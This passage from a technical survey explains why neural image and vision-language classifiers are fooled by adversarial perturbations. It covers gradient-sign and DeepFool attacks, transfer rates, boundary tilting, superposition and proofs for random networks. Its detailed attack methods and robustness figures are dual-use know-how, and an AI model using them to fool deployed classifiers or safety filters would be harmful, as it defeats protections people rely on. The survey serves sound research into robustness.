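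The theory only partly explains the 65% figure. A gradient-sign step computed for softmax regression fools it 99.9% of the time. If the maxout network were nearly the same linear classifier, the adversarial digits made for it should have fooled softmax regression almost as often. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their hypothesis accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

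Recent results show that transfer can be weak. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) reports tests of an iterated attack, with a budget of 2/255, on models that match photographs with captions. Images made to fool one model, ALBEF, succeeded on it 77% or 86% of the time, depending on the measure, but only 12% to 24% of the time on three other models. This is a hard test of the linear account, because the budget was tiny and many small steps can fit a perturbation closely to one model's gradient. Still, the results show that a direction shared by all networks isn't always strong enough to fool them at budgets the eye can't detect.

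### DeepFool: linearise, solve, repeat

The hand-worked network was easy to fool once the attacker recomputed the gradient. DeepFool builds this into a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the worst one within a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from the fact that the linear case has an exact solution. Their algorithm repeats these steps until the label changes:

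1. Compute the score and input gradient of every class at the current image.
2. For each rival class, divide its score gap from the original class by the size of the difference between the two gradients. This is the distance to the boundary if the network were linear.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.

As with a linear classifier, the size in step 2 is the Euclidean norm when distance is Euclidean and the L1 norm when distance is measured by the max norm. The search tends to end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. With two classes, the procedure amounts to Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by following its tangents.

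On the hand-worked network in the max norm, DeepFool first divides the score of 0.7 by 5 + 1 = 6 and darkens both pixels by 0.117. Unit A switches off during this step, so the score only falls to 0.1. The gradient is now (2, −2), and a further move of 0.1/4 = 0.025 brings the score to zero. The total change in x₁ is 0.142, compared with a true minimum of 0.125. The single gradient-sign step does not bring the score to zero at any budget up to 0.5.

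DeepFool is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On real networks it usually needed fewer than three rounds, which is evidence that the networks are close to linear over short distances. The table compares its perturbations with those of the gradient-sign step. For the gradient-sign step, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε that fooled each network on 90% of images. Perturbation sizes are given as fractions of the image's size in the same norm.

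| Network and data | Euclidean, DeepFool | Euclidean, one step | Max norm, DeepFool | Max norm, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

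For GoogLeNet, the one-step perturbation is about 25 times as large as DeepFool's in the Euclidean norm. Much of that gap comes from the choice of norm, because the gradient-sign step changes every pixel by the full amount and so has nearly the largest Euclidean norm possible under a limit on the change per pixel. In the max norm, for which the step is designed, the ratio is between about 1.9 and 3 for the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even this ratio overstates the error of the single step, because DeepFool stops at a different distance for each image, while the single step uses one ε that has to be large enough for nine images in ten.

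The single step is still much faster. On GoogLeNet it took 80 milliseconds per image, while DeepFool took 800. On the Network in Network, the single step took 180 milliseconds, DeepFool 1.1 seconds, and the search used in 2013 more than 50 seconds. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the single step failed to fool a network on some images, even with a very large ε. In the small ReLU network, this happened because a unit switched off and the remaining slope pointed in a different direction.

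### One step against current models

The attack needs a model's weights, so researchers test it on models they can download or train. The table gives the accuracy of five recent image and vision-language models, none of which were trained to resist attack. "Many steps" means the strongest iterated attack or set of attacks in the comparison.

| Model | Source | Budget | Clean | One step | Many steps |
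|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Evans and colleagues | 0.06 | 95.0% | 18.7% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Liu and colleagues | 4/255 | 67.5% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Liu and colleagues | 4/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | Syfullah and Khalil | 4/255 | 72.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt | *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation* | 0.1 | 100% | 91.2% | 8.4% |

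ResNet-18 is a standard convolutional network. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) also measured how much each attack distorted the images. The root-mean-square change in pixel values was about 0.037 for the iterated attack and about 0.06 for the single step, although both had the same max-norm limit. The iterated attack did more harm with less distortion because it could leave some pixels nearly unchanged.

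CLIP labels a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages its accuracy over six widely differing image collections. On general objects, a single attack step cut the ViT-B/32 version's accuracy from 93.3% to 47.2%. On aircraft models, it cut accuracy from 20.6% to 0.2%. Aircraft types look much alike, so the boundaries between them probably lie closer to the images, and a step in roughly the right direction is enough to cross one. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.4% on general objects and to zero on aircraft, so accuracy on general objects stayed at 47.2% because the single-step attack is weak.

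In *Can Quantum Layers offer Performance and Security Advantages in Vision-Language Models?*, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about pictures, to judge statements about where objects are as true or false. They then attacked only the pictures. After one step, the model got 50% right, but they used only 40 examples, and the figure could easily have been 35% or 65% with a larger sample. The iterated attack, with 100 updates from each of five random starts, left no correct answers. When they ran the iterated attack on a substitute model and transferred the images, the target got only 25% right, which is lower than after one step on the target itself.

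One-step results overstate robustness most for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), the network still classified more than 90% of images correctly after a single-step attack with a fairly large perturbation budget, but the iterated attack reduced its accuracy to 8.4%.

A larger budget doesn't necessarily make up for a poor direction. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports one-step attack results on a vision transformer that classifies 97.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The transformer's accuracy is 22.58% at a budget of 8/255 and still 12.67% at 64/255. On a two-class linear model, the same eightfold increase would move every score eight times as far toward the wrong class.

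Part of the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks could arise even in softmax regression, where the gradient also mixes rival classes and a random start can help, so the gap does not measure nonlinearity alone. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tracked the gradient along the path of an iterated attack on a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. The attack started from a random point within a budget of 0.1 and moved by 0.025 at each step. After the first step, the network already misclassified most of the 3,000 tracked images. The gradients at successive steps were only moderately aligned, and the alignment fell as the attack went on. In a separate test with 20 steps and three random starts, the network misclassified all 10,000 images.

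## Enlarged digits: does the number of pixels cause the weakness?

The linear explanation depends on the number of inputs, n, as well as on near-linear behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the shift in a linear score, εmn for weights of average size m, can grow in proportion to n. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture. A linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are much stronger. If this explains why classifiers are weak, larger images should be easier to attack.

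### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument accounts only for the shift, although the score of the unaltered image is also a sum over n pixels. If weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes as the image grows, the score and the shift both grow in proportion to n. Their ratio, which determines whether the shift is large enough to change the label, therefore stays the same.

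They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels using linear interpolation. They added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes and trained a linear SVM on each version. They then moved the test digits along the weight vector, the most harmful direction for a given Euclidean distance, just far enough for the SVM to misclassify 99% of them.

| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
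|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 784 | 40,000 |
| Error on clean digits | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Euclidean budget for 99% errors | 4.6 | 31 |
| Root-mean-square change per pixel | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The Euclidean budget is almost seven times as large for the enlarged digits, but only because it adds up the changes to 51 times as many pixels. The change per pixel is the same, and the altered digits look equally distorted at both sizes.

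The weights of the two SVMs also looked like the same picture at two resolutions. A penalty on squared weights would produce this. Suppose one pixel with a weight of 0.6 becomes four identical pixels. A weight of 0.15 on each gives the same score as before, but the sum of squared weights drops from 0.36 to 0.09, so spreading the weight evenly reduces the penalty. The L1 norm stays at 0.6, so a gradient-sign step shifts the score as much as it did before the enlargement.

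The experiment shows that a linear classifier can take in 51 times as many pixels without becoming any easier to fool. It can't show what happens when a larger image has more detail, because interpolated pixels contain almost no new information.

### A linear classifier with no adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and near one on the right.

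Suppose the weights are exactly 0 and 1 and the bias is −2,500. An image with a black right half then scores −2,500, and one with a white right half scores 2,500. A gradient-sign step of 0.25 changes either score by 1,250. This is far more than the shift of 9.8 in the earlier 784-pixel example, but only half the 2,500 needed to reach the boundary. The label changes only when the right half has passed mid-grey, at which point a person would also label the image differently.

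Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but it still refutes the stronger of two claims in the 2014 paper, that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. It does not refute the weaker claim, that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that the altered 3s and 7s are the same phenomenon as the panda that GoogLeNet misclassified as a gibbon. The panda's perturbation looks like fine-grained noise and is invisible in the altered image, while the digits' perturbation consists of broad, smooth shapes that are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that people would not connect those shapes with 3s and 7s, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. On this view, the attack on a 3 partly erases the average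 3 and draws in the average 7, so it is no surprise that a simple model misclassifies the result. Enlarging the digits did not make their perturbation any less visible, so image size can't explain why the two perturbations look so different.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary has to separate the classes inside that part, but it also extends beyond it. Real images hardly vary in some directions, and tilting the boundary along one of these brings it close to every image with almost no effect on accuracy.

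In an example with two features, the first averages −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and the second is always 0. For any image, a classifier with weights (1, 0) therefore gives the same score as one with weights (1, 10). The class averages are a Euclidean distance of 1 from the first classifier's boundary but only 0.1 from the second's. In the max norm, the distances are 1 and 0.09. The second classifier is easier to fool because an attacker can change the second feature, which never varies in real images.

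Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by comparing a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the closer class average. The nearest-centroid classifier's weights point from one average to the other, and the deviation angle is the angle between those weights and the weights of the classifier being measured. In the example, this angle is 0° for weights (1, 0) and 84° for weights (1, 10). If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, its distance from each is half the distance between them times the cosine of the deviation angle.

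They justify this baseline with mirror images. The mirror image of an input is the nearest point with the opposite score, found by reflecting the input through the boundary. By their definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting either class produces exactly the other, as it does for the half-noise images. Only the nearest-centroid classifier can meet this condition, and even it does not on most problems.

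A boundary can tilt a lot with very little loss of accuracy. If the data follow a normal distribution and their variance along the tilt is a millionth of their variance across the boundary, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data. The same tilt can move the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

### Regularisation controls the tilt

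Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs on the original 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation to see how far real training tilts a boundary. The deviation angle was 4° with the strongest regularisation, where the weights were almost the difference between the average digits, and 83° with the weakest, where the weights looked like noise. By the cosine rule, the class averages were about eight times closer to the boundary at 83° than at 4°. The test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that, the training error fell towards zero while the test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

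The contrast was sharper with the half-noise images, 5% of which Tanay and Griffin replaced with pure noise so that no classifier could get below an error of 2.5%. A regularised SVM deviated by 3° and had only very weak adversarial examples. An SVM without regularisation fitted all the training images, including the pure noise, and deviated by 87°. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it, much like those that fool GoogLeNet. Both classifiers are linear and take 10,000 pixels, so neither linearity nor the number of pixels can explain the difference. In Karpathy's linear ImageNet classifiers, weaker regularisation likewise gave noisier weights and less visible perturbations.

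Tanay and Griffin conjecture that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same overfitting. Their only evidence is that the perturbations look alike, and some of their results on linear models make the explanation less simple. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the SVM's test error was only 1.2%, but its deviation angle was 86°. An attacker could change its classification by altering pixels at the edge of the image that are not part of the digit. After whitening, which rescales combinations of pixels in a similar way, the test error was 1.5% and a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the classification, far too small for an image file to store. In both cases, they had chosen the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Good accuracy on test images therefore doesn't mean that the boundary is far away, and a weight penalty may not help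 when a classifier works on rescaled features instead of raw pixels.

### Weights of size one over the square root of n

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, questioned a different assumption of the 2014 argument, that the average weight m keeps its size as n grows. Before training, a network's weights are random, and standard practice gives them a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. Otherwise signals would grow or fade from layer to layer. A unit with n inputs therefore has weights of typical size 1/√n, and the shift εmn becomes

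ε × (1/√n) × n = ε√n

They prove that this rate holds for a large class of untrained rectifier networks, with fully connected or convolutional layers in any order. They write the derivative of a score with respect to one pixel as a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a rectifier on it is off. Because the weights are random with mean zero, the cross-terms between paths vanish when the sum is squared and averaged. Each unit with k inputs on a path then contributes a factor of 1/k, which is the variance of its weight, 2/k, times ½ because its rectifier is off half the time.

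With one hidden layer of h units, for example, each pixel has h paths to the score. Each path contributes 1/n × 1/h to the mean square of that pixel's gradient entry, so together they contribute 1/n. The h cancels, as does the size of every hidden layer in a deeper network. Each entry of the gradient therefore has a typical size of 1/√n, and the L1 norm of the gradient grows as √n. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grows at the same rate.

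The proof assumes that a rectifier's state is independent of the weights, which is only approximately true. It doesn't cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. It also concerns only the slope at the image, so showing whether a step of finite size changes a random network's label needs a separate proof.

### Three scalings compared

In the 784-pixel classifier with weights of ±0.05, a gradient-sign step of 0.25 shifts the score by 9.8. The table gives the shift at 40,000 pixels if the weights keep their size, shrink as 1/√n or shrink as 1/n, along with the new score of an image that scored 4 at the smaller size. In one score column, the new weights are an enlarged copy of the old pattern, so all the pixels' contributions grow together. In the other, the weights are unrelated to the image, so the contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root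 of their number.

| Size of the weights | Weight at 40,000 pixels | Shift | Score with an enlarged pattern | Typical score with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.05 | 500 | 204 | 28.6 |
| Proportional to 1/√n | 0.007 | 70 | 28.6 | 4 |
| Proportional to 1/n | 0.00098 | 9.8 | 4 | 0.56 |

The distance to the boundary in the max norm is the score divided by the L1 norm of the weights. In every row, it is 0.10 with an enlarged pattern, the same as at 784 pixels, and 0.014 with random weights, about a seventh as large. The size of the weights cancels out, so the distance depends only on how they relate to the image.

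Goodfellow and colleagues' formula correctly gives the shift with constant weights, which grows 51-fold. But the step doesn't become 51 times as effective at changing labels in either case. For that to happen, the clean image's score would have to stay at 4 while its 40,000 contributions kept their size, which would require them to cancel more completely than they would by chance. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs match the enlarged pattern, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem describes random weights. It is not yet settled which of the two a trained network resembles.

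### Enlarged photographs after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues answered this with an experiment much like the one on digits. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The networks had the same number of weights, nearly the same structure and equal accuracy. Even so, the L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √n, as it does before training, and an iterated attack succeeded more often on larger images.

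A regularised linear SVM learned to ignore the enlargement, while ordinarily trained convolutional networks did not. Enlarging the photographs adds no new information, so this supports Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' view that the weakness comes from the classifiers rather than the images. They also found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images. They suggest that networks return to roughly their initial behaviour away from the training data.

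Adversarial training made the weakness depend less on image size. Accuracy barely fell at first, but it was starting to fall more noticeably by the time the dependence had nearly disappeared. On real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, adversarial training at full size gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than shrinking the photographs first, so the extra pixels helped a network trained to resist attack.

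Another test changed how the network shrinks its images. An average-pooling layer replaces a block of k values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1/k instead of being random and about 1/√k in size. In theory, if a network shrinks its images only by average pooling, its gradients should not depend on n. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that skipped positions or kept only the largest value in each block. But they were less robust than the theory predicted, because training made their gradients about ten times larger than at the start.

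The budget in the enlargement experiment was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level. A first-order approximation is most accurate for such small changes. The slope at the image predicts the damage less accurately at the usual budget of 8/255, which is about 40 times as large.

### Real detail instead of copied pixels

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, avoided artificial enlargement by shrinking large images to between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks to recognise vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or the AI generator that had produced a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel that an iterated attack needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

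Larger images needed smaller changes. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell about 6-fold for food pictures and more than 20-fold for generated pictures between the smallest and largest images. The square-root rule predicts a 39-fold fall, because the side of the image grows 6.25-fold and the change is squared. Among undefended convolutional networks on these two collections, the fall ranged from 8-fold to 130-fold. The change shrinks with image size, in line with the rule, but how much it shrinks depends heavily on the network and the task.

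These results don't isolate the number of pixels, because a larger photograph also shows finer detail. A network may learn to depend on faint patterns that are easy to disturb. The effect was strongest for generated pictures, where the patterns that indicate the right answer are probably faintest.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested a different argument from dimension, which attributes the weakness to the geometry of high-dimensional space instead of the classifier. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the volume. If the images of a class were spread fairly evenly through the cube of possible pixel values, almost all of them would lie near the boundary of any classifier. But the researchers found that the share of the cube that each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. The theorems' lower bound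 on the probability of an adversarial example then falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The volume estimates are rough because they rely on dozens of altered copies of each photograph. The researchers leave open whether the trend they measured comes from the images or from the networks.

### Class regions that fill the space

A third kind of dimension, neither the number of pixels nor the spread of real images, is the subject of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider all the inputs to which a network gives a certain class with a probability above 90%, most of which look nothing like that class. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then count the directions in which the samples vary:

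dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are taken along the principal directions of the samples. The result is 3,072 if the samples vary equally along 3,072 directions and 1 if they vary along only one.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region for a class has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. For an ImageNet network, the region has more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image. In a simple model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in n-dimensional space, the squared distance from a random point to the region is about (n − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about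 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250, and random noise lay further from those regions. For some classes in the most robust networks, the samples began to look like horses or dogs. All 18 networks take the same 3,072 features, so the number of inputs can't explain why some are much harder to fool.

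It is less clear that the dimension of the region is the cause. The half-noise images are a counterexample to the idea that many dimensions are enough to cause the weakness. In a random-noise image, the right half averages close to mid-grey, so a small change puts the image in either class. Samples made this way would still be mostly noise and vary in nearly all 10,000 directions, yet real images of both classes are as far from the boundary as they can be. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation, because samples that start as noise and move only a short way keep almost all of the noise's dimensions. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise and from real photographs rise and fall together across their networks, which makes the measure more useful in practice than the counterexample suggests.

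They also object that the linear explanation can't account for why iterated attacks work better than a single step. This is a fair criticism of the claim that networks are nearly linear over the whole budget, although iterated attacks can also beat a single step on softmax regression, which has no hidden layers.

### Concepts that share directions

Another recent explanation is based on how a network represents concepts. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each concept, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent more concepts if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one concept also activates others a little.

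As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, so the interference usually stays small. An attacker can make it large by changing many concepts together. Suppose 100 concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.1 in absolute value. Activating three of them by 0.05 changes the reading for "dog" by at most 0.015. Changing all 100 by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add, changes it by 0.5. The total is again εmn, with concepts in place of pixels.

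Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their best evidence comes from small networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When fewer of the 100 numbers were active at a time, the networks packed more of them into the hidden units and mostly became easier to attack, except around the point where they stored pairs of numbers in exactly opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

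For a real image classifier, ResNet-18, the evidence is indirect. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well a second network could rebuild a layer's outputs from a few concepts at a time. The second network did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that the last stage of ResNet-18 had an average of 126 active concepts for clean images, 128 after a gradient-sign step and 351 after an iterated attack. If attacks succeed through interference in that stage, the single step hardly uses it.

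Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Their main test uses a network with two linear layers, E and then D, where E has fewer outputs than there are classes. For an attack that turns class j into class k, they derive the best Euclidean perturbation:

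δ proportional to Eᵀ(d_k − d_j)

Here d_k and d_j are the rows of D for the two classes. Perturbations from an iterated attack matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

But two linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them amount to softmax regression, and the formula is the familiar rule of moving along the difference between two classes' weights. The close match therefore confirms the linear calculation as much as it confirms superposition. Superposition adds a reason for the weights to overlap as they do. It also helps to explain why attacks transfer. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% when the data led the networks to arrange their classes in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues found attacks with a similar structure on vision transformers,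 most of which had a narrow layer before the scores.

Superposition can't be the whole explanation, because some classifiers are easy to fool without it. Logistic regression on the 3s and 7s, for example, computes a single score directly from the pixels, so no concepts have to share a direction.

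## Networks with random weights, where one step provably works

Experiments on trained networks show how often one gradient step changes the label, but they can't prove that it must, because nobody knows in advance which weights training will produce. An untrained network is easier to analyse because its weights are random draws from a known distribution, so probability theory can predict the size of its output and gradient. The proof that gradients grow with the number of pixels relied on this randomness, but it covered only the gradient at the input. Later theorems cover a step of finite length.

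The labels of an untrained network mean nothing, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign. The results still matter for trained networks, because training usually starts from random weights like these.

### The two-layer model

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyse a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of k units and one output:

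f(x) = (1/√k) × (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + a₂ψ(w₂·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x))

The function ψ is the hidden units' nonlinearity, such as the rectifier. Each output weight a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector w are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the vector's length is close to 1. The input x has Euclidean length √d, so its features have a typical size of 1. Each weighted sum w·x is then a standard normal draw.

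### The proof in three steps

The output is small because it is a sum of k terms of order 1 with random signs, divided by √k. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum is of order √k and the output is of order 1. With rectifiers, the output is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation √½, or 0.71.

The gradient is not small by comparison. It is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) × (a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + aₖψ′(wₖ·x)wₖ)

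This is a sum of vectors that point in random directions, and the same cancellation gives it a length of order 1. With rectifiers the length is about 0.71, because half the units are off and contribute nothing.

In a rectifier network without biases, the output equals the dot product of the gradient and the input. If the two pointed the same way, the output would be about 0.71√d. It is only of order 1 because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The output is therefore small relative to the size of the gradient, so the decision boundary is close to the input.

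If the function were exactly linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ along the gradient would bring the output to zero. The third part of the proof shows that the gradient barely changes over that distance. For smooth nonlinearities, Bubeck and colleagues bound the second derivatives and find that a move of length R changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Rectifiers have no second derivative at the kink, so the proof has to count the units that switch on or off. A fixed move of length R, perpendicular to x, turns the input through an angle of about R/√d, so it switches any given unit with probability about R/(π√d). But the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so an estimate for one fixed direction isn't enough. Bubeck and colleagues cover the surrounding ball with a fine grid of points, show that the gradient is stable at all of them at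 once, and then bound how many units can switch between neighbouring points.

A simple inequality combines the three estimates. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length along the step, the true change in the output differs from the linear prediction by at most a tenth of that prediction. Bubeck and colleagues choose a step whose predicted change is at least ten times the output, which is more than enough to flip the sign. The length of this step depends on the required probability of success but not on d. They call the result "a theoretical confirmation of the hypothesis" that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

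### An input with 10,000 features

With d = 10,000, the input has length 100. For a rectifier network, the linear prediction of the distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/0.71, which is distributed like the absolute value of a standard normal draw. The table gives the share of random networks whose output would change sign after a step if this prediction were exact.

| Length of the step | Share of the input's length | Typical change per feature | Networks flipped |
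|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 38% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 68% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.02 | 95% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03 | 99.7% |

A step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the output by 0.007. Random noise would have to be about as long as the input to flip the output's sign.

These figures follow from the typical sizes, and the theorem guarantees much less at this scale. For rectifiers, the width k must exceed a constant multiple of d(log d)², while (log k)⁴ must stay below a constant multiple of d/log d. If the unspecified constants were all 1, a network would need more than two million inputs to meet both conditions, so the theorem would not cover one with 10,000.

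The experiments suggest that the proof is loose. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks for each combination of d and k and tried 100 inputs on each. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a step along the gradient flipped every sign, and the step size needed hardly depended on d or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones needed larger d and k before every sign flipped.

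### The gradient or its sign

The attack in these theorems takes a step along the gradient itself, with the step's size measured in the Euclidean norm. Montanari and Wu (2022) note this difference from the fast gradient sign method in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

Using the gradient's sign instead of the gradient itself makes little difference in the two-layer model. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient's entries behave almost like independent normal draws, so its L1 norm is about 0.8√d times its Euclidean norm. A gradient-sign step therefore changes the output about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. With 10,000 features, changing each one by 0.0125 has the same predicted effect as a gradient step of length 1. The third part of Bubeck and colleagues' proof covers every direction in the ball, so the linear prediction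 is reliable for the sign step too.

Bubeck and colleagues add that an attacker on a rectifier network could use the same direction for all inputs, a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, which would be the gradient's direction if every unit were on. Since about half the units are on at any input, this direction is about 45° from the true gradient, and a step along it has to be about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient.

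### Removing the limits on width

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks of any constant depth, but each layer has to be much narrower than the one before. The attacker follows the gradient continuously or in many small steps, over a total distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

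Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient keeps at least a constant length throughout a ball around the input, so each small step against the gradient lowers the output. Their proof relies on layers that get narrower, because a random matrix that maps many numbers to far fewer can still produce every possible output when a large share of its inputs are set to zero. The rectifiers therefore can't reduce the gradient to zero.

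The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so the weakness comes from the network. It therefore applies even to problems that have a robust classifier, unlike the geometric arguments that any classifier must be vulnerable on certain data.

Bubeck and colleagues replaced the many small steps with one and allowed hidden layers wider than the input, but only in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to networks with any constant number of layers, provided no layer is exponentially wider than another. The proof compares gradients layer by layer and depends on the narrowest layer the signal has passed through, because the image of a ball of inputs can't have more dimensions than that layer has units.

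The guarantee weakens with depth, since Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound on the gradient halves with every added layer and the step they allow grows exponentially. They also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, there is a constant probability that a random rectifier network computes almost the same output for every input, so that it has no adversarial examples but is also useless as a classifier.

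Because earlier proofs had upper limits on width, extremely wide networks might still have been more robust. Montanari and Wu proved that they aren't. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas the earlier ones had shown this for every direction around the input.

The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network's function. Montanari and Wu observe that the slopes of the hidden units depend on the weights only through the k sums w·x. Once these sums are fixed, the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x are still random and independent of the sums, so the proof can treat those parts as new draws. The result holds at any width that grows with d, and also for the random functions that networks approach as their width becomes infinite. It covers nonlinearities much rougher than those in common use.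 For these, the probability of success tends to one as d and the width grow, but the theorem gives no rate.

### Convolutional networks

All these networks are fully connected. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so the entries of its full weight matrix are not independent.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gets around this with a symmetry. Each position in the input holds a list of numbers, one per channel. Applying the same rotation to all of these lists has the same effect as drawing another, equally likely set of first-layer weights. If the nonlinearity is odd, so that negating the input negates the output, then at least half of the rotated versions of an input give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less. With many channels, the space of rotations behaves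 like the high-dimensional cube, in that any set that fills half of it lies close to almost every point. Almost every input therefore has a close neighbour on the other side of the boundary.

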